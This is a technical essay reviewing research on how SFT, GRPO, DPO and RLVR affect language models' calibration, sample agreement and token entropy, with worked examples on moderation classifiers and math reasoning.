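Suppose a moderation model writes ten traces about the same post. Seven end in "unsafe" with probability 0.99, and three end in "safe" with probability 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for "unsafe". The average for "unsafe" is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10, or about 0.70. Each trace ends with an extreme probability, yet the model is far from certain about the post. Its uncertainty lies in which trace it will write, and the final token's probability doesn't reflect that because it is computed after the trace is written.

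Calibration differs between a single run and the average over runs. If 70% of posts like this one are unsafe, and 70% of runs give the verdict "unsafe" whether or not the post is, a single run is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, but its confidence is 0.99. The averaged score for "unsafe" is 0.70 on every such post, and that verdict is right 70% of the time.

An extreme confidence reading can be justified because, as Finlay and colleagues point out, a trace can reveal whether the attempt succeeded. Checking whether the trace has done so requires comparing confidence with accuracy.

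### Three Qwen3 models after SFT and GRPO

Yaldiz and colleagues made that comparison for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 CommonsenseQA questions and, separately, on 500 messages from an OpenAI moderation dataset. They tested on the remaining data and on two datasets the models had not trained on, OpenBookQA (science questions) and XSTest (safe and unsafe requests). The last two columns average over all 12 combinations of model and test.

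| Training | CommonsenseQA ECE, 1.7B | CommonsenseQA ECE, 4B | CommonsenseQA ECE, 8B | Accuracy, all tests | ECE, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.168 | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 0.074 | 0.088 | 0.060 | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 0.244 | 0.170 | 0.148 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with calibration loss | 0.160 | 0.129 | 0.106 | 86.3% | 0.085 |

GRPO lowered ECE only because accuracy rose. In models this overconfident, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That sum rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, from 0.983 to 0.993 on average, so the models probably became slightly more confident as well as more accurate. For the smallest model, the sum was 1.00 on both moderation sets, so its confidence was practically 1 on every message.

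*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLVR raises confidence on math problems and worsens overconfidence. The two results are compatible because the Qwen3 models started with almost no room for confidence to rise.

The starting models were already badly overconfident, so these experiments don't show that GRPO creates overconfidence. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that it would also push a well-calibrated model toward overconfidence, but they did not test one. They also used the test set to choose the best checkpoint from each run, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

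A bigger problem is that only the GRPO models reasoned before answering, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of having a reasoning trace to copy from.

Chegini and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by running the same models with it switched on and off. One was a Llama 3 8B safety classifier, fine-tuned on labeled examples with written reasoning but without reinforcement learning. Most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9 with reasoning, while many fell between 0.3 and 0.7 without it. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe items, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy. They found the same trade-off in ordinary chat models prompted to reason and in dedicated reasoning models.

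Much of the gap between SFT and GRPO in the table could therefore come from the reasoning. The reward can still contribute, as it did when Xie and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same data and GRPO produced polarized yes/no verdicts. Adding an SFT model that reasons and a GRPO model that doesn't would separate the effects of reasoning and reward.

### Looking for a trace with moderate confidence

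Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes does, so Yaldiz and colleagues checked whether the models ever produced a moderate final probability before GRPO training. They sampled 64 traces for each training question. The final token had a probability above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of traces on CommonsenseQA, depending on model size, and in 94.6% to 99.8% on the moderation data. They concluded that GRPO had no calibrated traces to reinforce.

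The measurement is convincing, but it does not fully explain the failure. GRPO's reward here depends only on whether the answer is right, so it would not have reinforced a well-calibrated trace even if the model had written one. The count also does not measure how often the 64 verdicts on a question disagreed. In the moderation example above, no trace ends with moderate confidence, but the model's average probability across traces is still 0.70.

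A second experiment shows that the final token depends little on the question. Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning trace with one written for a different question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new trace's answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of that answer was again very close to 1.

### A separate loss for the decision token

Their remedy trains the decision token separately from the reasoning. The loss is

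L = L(GRPO) + λ × L(decision),

with λ set to 0.001. They set the GRPO advantage of the decision token to zero, so that GRPO trains only the other tokens. The second term is a cross-entropy loss on the decision token. After a right answer, its target is probability 1 for that answer. After a wrong answer, the target is an equal split among all the options. Pushing the wrong answer any lower could make the model reason toward one option and then choose another.

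With two options, this loss favors a calibrated token. Suppose that after traces of a certain kind, "unsafe" is the right label with probability p, and the model writes it with probability q. The target for "unsafe" is 1 if the model correctly writes "unsafe", 0 if it correctly writes "safe", and ½ if it is wrong. The average target is

qp × 1 + (1 − q)(1 − p) × 0 + [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p] × ½ = (p + q)/2.

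This is halfway between q and p, so the loss keeps moving q toward p until the two are equal. With more options, q can settle at a value different from p. If four options have chances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of being right, the same calculation settles at 0.5 for the first, which is underconfident.

The trained models stayed overconfident on CommonsenseQA, so training probably stopped well short of that balance, as one might expect with such a small λ. Still, average ECE was 0.085, compared with 0.133 after ordinary GRPO, and average accuracy was about the same. On OpenBookQA, the two larger models had an ECE below 0.02, lower than after SFT. The loss of accuracy was clearest on CommonsenseQA, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.2%, compared with 81.8% after ordinary GRPO.

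Isotonic regression, which takes less compute than the new loss, did better on the moderation data. It fits a rising curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy after training. Applied to the ordinary GRPO models, it cut ECE to between 0.041 and 0.049, compared with 0.071 to 0.087 for the new loss alone. Using both gave 0.028 to 0.038. On XSTest, which supplied no data for fitting the curve, average ECE was 0.085 for GRPO with the curve and 0.049 for the new loss with the curve.

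Yaldiz and colleagues report no AUROC, so these figures leave open whether the scores became better at identifying errors.

A decision model can be underconfident after reinforcement learning. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) presents models trained with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, and measures confidence as the highest probability a model gives to any option. On 7,800 test cases, the 27-billion-parameter version that can reason before deciding was underconfident on average.

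### What averaging recovers in content moderation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They used GRPO to train models on three of the company's moderation tasks and found that the label probabilities formed two peaks, near 0 and 1, which made it hard to set a threshold.

They applied the averaging identity by sampling several traces and taking the mean label probability. Some scores moved from the extremes into the middle. To measure the benefit, they set the threshold so that 90% of flagged items were true violations and recorded the share of all violations caught. The table shows the gain on one task over a single trace at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token.

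| Traces averaged, at temperature 1 | Gain in share of violations caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points |
| 4 | 5 points |
| 8 | 3 points |
| 32 | 5 points |

Most of the gain came from changing the temperature, since one sampled trace already gave 3 points. Averaging added at most 2 more points, and none with eight traces. The smoother scores are useful for setting a threshold, but these results are weak evidence that averaging improves detection.

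Changing the prompt had a much larger effect on another task. Liu and colleagues had the model write a first decision, answer specific questions about the evidence, and then write a final decision. At the same 90% precision, the share of violations caught rose from 5% to 59%. If the model had only copied its first decision, the final one would be at least as extreme, so the questions probably helped, though the comparison does not isolate their effect.

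Averaging over traces can recover only the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter safety model that reasons about text and images before giving a verdict. The model gave 99.8% of its verdicts a score of practically 0 or 1, and two traces for the same text reached different verdicts only 2.5% of the time. If a prompt's traces split seven to three between the two verdicts, two traces drawn at random would disagree 42% of the time, so at most about 6% of the prompts can have been that uncertain.

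The model made far more mistakes than that. Its F1 score of 79% on text replies means roughly 54 errors for every 100 harmful replies it caught. Its reasoning traces must have agreed on most of these errors, so averaging their scores would still have given an extreme one.

For some moderation tasks, developers may not need a reasoning trace. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, removed the reasoning from a safety model's training while keeping everything else fixed, and accuracy did not fall. Chegini and colleagues, however, found that reasoning improved accuracy, and they kept the benefits of running with and without it by averaging the scores from the two. On one set of questions about COVID-19, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 79.2% of unsupported answers with the averaged score, 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning.

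### Confidence across the whole trace

So far GRPO's confidence looks nearly useless after reasoning. Li and colleagues found the opposite on math problems, but they measured a different quantity. At each position in the trace, they computed

c = −(1/20) × Σ ln p(token),

summed over the 20 most likely next tokens. This score is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. They averaged it over all the positions in the trace. The result can exceed 1, so it can rank traces but has no ECE.

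Besides SFT and GRPO, they tested on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own traces and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token. They evaluated confidence at three stages.

Before any reasoning, the distilled model's confidence best predicted which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.644. During reasoning, the SFT model's confidence was the most useful for deciding which weak traces to abandon. On AIME 2024, stopping low-confidence traces until only 30% of the tokens remained raised the SFT model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

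For the third stage, they sampled 256 complete traces per problem and combined the answers in several ways. The table gives average accuracy on four math benchmarks.

| Training | Majority vote of all traces | Vote among the 10% most confident | Single most confident trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| SFT | 59.8% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

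Only GRPO's confidence clearly improved the vote. More than half of the 5.4-point gain came from AIME 2025, where the improvement amounts to three or four problems out of 30. But accuracy also rose by 3.5 points on MATH500, a much larger set.

This fits the final-token results because the probability of a whole transcript has two factors, P(r | q) for the trace and P(y | r, q) for the answer. Yaldiz and colleagues measured the second factor, which is close to 1 for nearly every trace. Li and colleagues' average also covers the trace, including places where several continuations were still plausible. In the GRPO model, right and wrong traces had similar confidence at the start and then separated. Using only the last 40% of each trace raised the filtered vote's accuracy slightly further, to 63.3%. In the distilled model, wrong traces ended with higher confidence than right ones, which explains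 why filtering made its vote less accurate.

Li and colleagues need confidence to rank traces for the same problem, which it can do even if all the values are far too high, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues need it to match accuracy across questions.

Trace length is another possible explanation for GRPO's advantage. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested the same token score on 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but took the lowest average over any 2,048 consecutive tokens in each trace. On MATH500, this score had an AUROC of 0.585 for telling right from wrong traces on the same problem, while preferring shorter traces gave 0.715. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.486, no better than chance. Average confidence over the whole trace, the measure Li and colleagues used, also lost its predictive value.

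That model had learned by imitating another model's traces, so it resembles Li and colleagues' SFT model more than their GRPO model. Neither it nor the SFT model gained much from filtering by confidence. The audit therefore doesn't refute the GRPO result, but Li and colleagues did not test whether picking the GRPO model's shortest traces would have worked as well as filtering by confidence.

Picking the single most confident trace did worse than a majority vote in all four models. The averaging identity suggests that this is because an answer's probability adds up over every trace that leads to it. If one trace leads to answer A with probability 0.3, and seven others lead to answer B with probability 0.1 each, the most likely trace leads to A even though B has a total probability of 0.7. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) makes this distinction and improves math and coding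 results by sharpening the combined distribution over answers rather than the one over complete traces.

GRPO can sharpen that combined distribution without changing the model's confidence in the final answer of each trace. In the moderation example, suppose "unsafe" is the right label and training makes the traces that reach it more common, until all ten do. The averaged probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.70 to 0.99. A developer who logged only the confidence of each final answer would have recorded 0.99 both before and after training.

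## Aligned models whose repeated samples all agree

In the moderation example, repeated sampling would have shown the change that the final-token probability did not. Verdicts are easy to compare because they come from a fixed list. Answers to open questions must first be grouped by meaning, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings that mean the same thing.

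*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, tests whether models are calibrated when confidence is measured by how often their replies agree in meaning. They drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1. For most open questions, a second language model shortened each reply to its core answer and judged which answers meant the same thing. For most math problems, they compared the final answers directly. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group of matching answers, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. This measures the accuracy of a vote among the replies, which can be higher than that of a single reply.

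### Why likelihood training should calibrate agreement

Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's replies fall into the largest group, that group is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every reply in that group a little less likely. Moving the group's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 would cut the average loss by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that agreement is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining leaves no improvement the network could easily have learned.

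Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on what the model can foresee, because it has to change the probabilities one token at a time. To multiply the probability of every reply in the largest group by m, before rescaling, the model must change each next-token probability as follows:

new P(token) ∝ old P(token) × [1 + (m − 1) × g],

where g is the chance that a reply continuing with that token ends up in the group. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 requires m = 0.643. If the largest group is "Paris", the opening word "Paris" has g = 1 and a factor of 0.643, while "Rome" has g = 0 and a factor of 1. The opening word "The" leaves the answer undecided, so if g is 0.7, its factor is 0.75. The model doesn't need to know the right answer to do this, but it does need to know how often it will end up answering "Paris".

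A model that works through a math problem usually can't predict its final answer in advance, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after a chain of thought. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on five pretrained Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's own final answers directly from the question. Calibration error was low where the adapters predicted those answers well. The adapters predicted poorly, and calibration error was high, for chain-of-thought replies and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

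### Pretrained, tuned and RLVR models

The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a full sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. With a chain of thought, the pretrained models were underconfident on math. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead. For example, if the most common answer gets 30 of 50 replies and is nearly always right, confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is close to 1.

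Many of the tuned models were overconfident. On competition-style math, the pretrained Qwen3-14B had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.03 when answering directly, while the tuned version's errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.95 across three answer styles. An error of 0.95 requires near-total agreement on answers that are almost all wrong, so how replies were formatted or filtered may have contributed.

Only one comparison in the paper separates the stages of tuning, and it uses versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This supports the prediction about DPO but provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. The November 2025 abstract attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", but the later conference abstract attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures", which fits the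 evidence better.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) test RLVR more directly in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions. Their confidence score is exp(−entropy), with entropy computed over groups of samples that have the same meaning. The score is 1 when all samples agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two answers. The table averages results on HotpotQA and three question sets the models had not trained on.

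| Model | ECE before | ECE after RLVR | AUROC before | AUROC after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.748 |

RLVR hardly changed either measure. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 30.8% and its ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257. Their sum, which is the upper limit on average confidence, rose from 0.48 to 0.56, so agreement probably increased, but less than accuracy did. The starting models had probably already been instruction-tuned, so the table can't show what RLVR would do to a freshly pretrained model.

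The reward did not discourage shared mistakes, because a wrong reply earned zero whether or not it matched the other wrong replies. Yu and colleagues added a term that rewards right replies for agreeing with the other samples and wrong replies for disagreeing. This raised average AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.87.

### Ten replies in one group

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports much stronger agreement in the tuned Qwen3-14B. Liu sampled ten replies to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into one group on 40% of questions when Liu grouped replies that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, and on 79% when Liu grouped them using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

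On these questions, sample agreement is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. Average token entropy, computed from a single reply, still had an AUROC of 0.603 on the 40%, which is a weak signal. Over all 790 questions, token entropy's AUROC was 0.599, slightly higher than the 0.548 and 0.542 for entropy over the two kinds of group.

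Liu then used character overlap to compare models on 200 of the questions.

| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, pretrained | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| The same after DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
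| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The contrast between the two Qwen models is large, but there is little evidence for Liu's conclusion that DPO is the main cause. In the Zephyr chain, DPO increased the number of questions whose samples all fell into one group by five out of 200, and SFT and DPO each reduced the average number of groups by about the same amount. In Tulu 3, the number of groups rose after DPO and RLVR. Qwen has not released an SFT-only version of its model, so nobody outside the company can determine which training stage caused the biggest drop.

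The size of the effect also depends heavily on how replies are grouped. Grouping by character overlap put all ten Mistral-7B Instruct replies in one group on 1% of questions. Grouping by embedding similarity did so on 78% of a 50-question subset with one embedding model and 92% with another, and a slightly stricter threshold cut these shares to 14% and 52%. The two embedding models' group counts had a correlation of only 0.033 across questions. Two measures of the same property should largely agree on which questions have it, but Liu treats this low correlation as independent confirmation. A third method, which groups two replies only if each implies the other, put all replies in one group on just 6% to 9% of questions for the tuned Qwen model.

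Short replies also inflate the measured agreement. Liu capped most replies at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the cap to 200 reduced how often the tuned Qwen model's samples all fell into one group from 32% to 8%, while the pretrained model's rate stayed near zero. Some loss of variety is therefore real, but part of the gap between the models probably reflects uniform wording rather than uniform answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also name TruthfulQA, which features popular misconceptions, as a case their theory doesn't cover.

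### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, avoid the grouping problem by measuring variety token by token. Their branching factor is

B = exp( total entropy of the reply / number of tokens ),

with entropy computed from natural logarithms. B is the effective number of equally likely tokens the model chooses from at each step.

Suppose a model writes four-token replies by picking one of four equally likely first tokens, each of which fixes the other three. The total entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, which is 0.35 per token. B is therefore 1.41, and 1.41⁴ is about 4, the number of possible replies. B is the same whether the replies are four ways of writing "Paris" or the names of four different cities, but sample agreement is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

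Yang and colleagues drew 50 replies per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Tuned models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their pretrained versions. At the start of a reply, it could fall by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2, which is about as narrow as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.955 and 0.045. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

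The drop is steepest at the start of a reply. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because tuned models learn openings such as "Sure" that lead into predictable text the pretrained model could already write. They tested this by having a small tuned model supply single words wherever a pretrained 70-billion-parameter model was unsure. The larger model's branching factor fell, and most of the inserted words came early.

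SFT accounts for much of the narrowing. In one public series of models, B on story writing fell from 4.05 to 2.35 during SFT, then to about 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. Over ten tokens, those values correspond to about 1.2 million, 5,100 and 2,300 effective continuations. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new replies from the model avoided part of the drop after SFT. In another series, OLMo 2, SFT cut B more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter model (42% against 21%) but less in the 13-billion one (15% against 26%).

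Converted in the same way, Liu's token entropies for the Zephyr chain are about 3.2 for the pretrained model, 2.9 after SFT and 2.2 after DPO. The standard deviation of token entropy across questions also fell, from 0.31 to 0.18, almost entirely during DPO. Token entropy fell by 34% in this chain and entropy over groups of replies by only 13%, although Liu argues that DPO collapses the variety of replies while leaving much of the token entropy intact.

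### What a saturated measure can't detect

Ten samples can all agree across a wide range of probabilities for the model's most likely answer. They usually match when that probability is 0.97 and almost always match when it is 0.9999. An increase from 0.97 to 0.9999 makes a different answer 300 times less likely, yet on most questions the measured agreement would be 1 both before and after.

If agreement reaches 1 on every question, its spread is zero, its AUROC is 0.5 and its ECE is one minus accuracy. A developer without correctness labels would then see no change in agreement, even if further training switched the model from a unanimous right answer to a unanimous wrong one. Until that point, the share of unanimous questions is more useful to log than average agreement, because it shows how much of the test set has no room for agreement to rise.

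Raising the temperature recovers only some of the variety. In Liu's test on 50 questions with five samples each, the one-group rate was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and still 38% at 1.5. Paraphrasing the question may recover more. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 2 with its RLHF-tuned chat version on paraphrased questions. Differences between paraphrases consistently accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the pretrained model's. Samples from a single wording can therefore agree even though another wording would produce a different answer.

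Another option is to estimate confidence using the pretrained model. *BaseCal* (2026) converts the tuned model's last-layer activations into an estimate of the pretrained model's, then uses the pretrained model's output layer to compute a confidence for the tuned model's reply. This reduced ECE by 43% on average relative to the best alternative that used no labels, across five datasets and three model families.

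Saturation is also far from universal. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, though agreement is not a probability of being right. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a tuned model, still revealed its uncertainty by giving three different guesses at Kalai's birthday.

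### When agreement is a fault

One of Liu's single-group questions is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. All ten replies correctly said that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body, and disagreement would have been a defect. Liu recommends distrusting sampling-based uncertainty when more than 5% of questions produce a single group, but a model that answers easy questions correctly every time would also exceed that threshold. A better check is how often the unanimous answers are right.

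Another question is what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride. The replies split between "The British are coming!", a popular misquotation, and "The Regulars are coming out", the historical version. Training that made all ten replies give the same version would raise agreement equally in either case, but it would raise accuracy only if they gave the historical one.

A request for a short story has no correct answer, so we can't use accuracy to decide how much a model's samples should agree. When the KL penalty coefficient β is small, RLHF can make the model choose one style almost every time, even if that style is only slightly preferred. The model then rarely writes other stories that readers would like almost as much. For a factual question, the same concentration is useful as long as the right answer gets the higher reward.

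## Entropy during reinforcement learning on checkable problems

In RLVR, the right answer does get the higher reward. Developers usually track average token entropy during these runs, and it tends to fall sharply. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open base models on math and coding problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps, and entropy ended near zero. This fall, called entropy collapse, worries developers because a model that keeps writing the same response stops discovering better ones and gives GRPO no differing responses to compare.

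Entropies in this section use natural logarithms, so two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69.

### Why entropy usually falls

A small change in one token's logit z changes the entropy H at that position by −p(ln p + H) times the size of the change, where p is the token's probability. Adding this up over the vocabulary gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(v) [ln p(v) + H] Δz(v) = −Cov(ln p, Δz),

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. The two expressions are equal because the average of ln p is −H. Entropy therefore falls when the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already likely.

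The size of Δz depends on the algorithm. Let A be a token's advantage, meaning its expected reward minus the average for that position, and η the step size. The plain policy gradient, on which PPO and GRPO build, changes each logit by ηpA. The natural policy gradient measures a step by how far it moves the model's output distribution, and changes each logit by ηA. The two results are

plain: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, pA)

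natural: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, A).

A model that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.500 nats. If the likely token earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. The covariance between log-probability and advantage, Cov(ln p, A), is then 0.222, and a natural-gradient step with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.478.

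If only the unlikely token earns the reward instead, the advantages become −0.2 and +0.8, the covariance becomes −0.222, and the same step raises the entropy to 0.522. With the plain gradient, the covariances for the two cases are 0.071 and −0.071, so entropy moves in the same directions but more slowly.

The rise in the second case is temporary. If the unlikely token keeps being rewarded, its probability passes 0.5, where entropy peaks at 0.69, and every further step lowers entropy. Without a reference-model penalty, any reward that consistently favors one token drives entropy toward zero, whichever token was more likely at the start.

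In real runs, entropy usually falls from the start because base models already tend to give right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Cui and colleagues checked this while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance started high and stayed positive throughout, and it closely tracked the rate at which entropy fell. It was higher on easy problems than on hard ones, where the responses the model favored were less often right.

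To first order, entropy falls only when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *STARE* that sampling likely tokens more often, and so reinforcing them more often, is not enough to lower it. In the two-token example, reinforcing a sampled likely token lowers entropy by 0.089η, and reinforcing a sampled unlikely one raises it by 0.355η. The model samples the likely token four times as often, so the two effects cancel exactly if both tokens have the same advantage.

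### How well the formula predicts real runs

The derivation assumes that each context has its own logits, so updating those in one context doesn't change the others. But a real network shares its weights across contexts. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found that the internal features a model computes for different texts point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. As a result, part of the update for a rewarded token also raises that token's probability in other contexts. Tomihari gives this as another reason why reinforcement learning makes models more confident.

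Two later tests of the covariance formula seem to disagree. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Cui and colleagues' estimate for individual tokens with the actual change in entropy and found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 in three models. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) found that covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between saved checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 13% in the size of the change.

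The two teams tested different calculations. Cui and colleagues use a shortcut for individual tokens that compares each one's log-probability with the average for the whole batch, even though some positions are far more uncertain than others. Hao and colleagues' own estimate uses the entropy at each position, and its rank correlation with the actual change was 0.61 to 0.72. Yu and colleagues computed the covariance over the full vocabulary at each position. They also used the actual logit changes from training, so their result supports the first equation above but doesn't test the step from advantages to logits.

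### A law linking accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues found that one curve fitted the relationship between entropy and accuracy in all their runs without entropy control:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. With the hypothetical values a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, a fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 raises accuracy from 21% to 37%. Using up the remaining 0.1 adds only three points, and accuracy can never exceed b − a, or 40%.

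For Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps of the same runs. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in math and 1.2 in coding. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for the same model and data. Cui and colleagues concluded that the model gains reward by losing entropy, and that its performance can't improve further once no entropy is left.

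A good fit doesn't show that raising accuracy requires lowering entropy, however. In an ordinary run, accuracy rises quickly and levels off while entropy falls quickly and levels off, so a smooth curve with two free constants is likely to fit both whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal, since other teams had seen different entropy patterns with other models and data. To test whether higher accuracy requires lower entropy, researchers have to change entropy on purpose.

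### What makes entropy fall faster or slower

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems under many settings. The table shows some of their runs. Accuracy is the average over five math benchmarks with 64 attempts per problem, and the last column gives the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts. Before training, accuracy was 20.4% and the share solved at least once was 68.4%.

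| Training | Entropy | Accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower clipping limit reduced to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower clipping limit raised to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
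| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Right answers only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The clipping limits, normally 0.8 and 1.2, apply to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. In a right answer, a token with an old probability of 0.01 is not pushed up further once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, because 1/0.9 is about 1.11. The upper limit therefore restricts the updates that would raise entropy by making unlikely tokens in right answers more likely. Raising it to 1.28, a technique called clip-higher, prevented entropy collapse. The lower limit mostly keeps unlikely tokens in wrong answers from becoming even less likely, so loosening it lowered entropy.

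Entropy also fell to 0.067 with no clipping limits, so clipping isn't the root cause. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the limits never applied. Entropy still dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, most sharply in the first 50 steps.

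Repeated updates on the same batch amplify the existing trend in entropy. They made it fall faster under the normal clipping limits and rise faster with clip-higher. Narrow training data also lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues compared random subsets of the problems with less varied subsets of the same size, and the less varied ones led to lower entropy at every size but one. Accuracy depended much less on the amount of data, and a model trained on 616 problems did about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

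Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. They found that a few tokens have far higher covariance than the rest, by their shortcut estimate. In Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step, it averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens and 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of the high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. Each method affects at most a few tokens in a thousand. In their tests, KL-Cov raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% in the 32-billion-parameter one. The documentation for verl, the open training library they used, now covers both methods on its *Recipe* page.

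In Jin and colleagues' runs, neither method improved accuracy over GRPO with four updates, though models trained with either method solved more problems at least once. When Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses ran into the length limit, and it never recovered.
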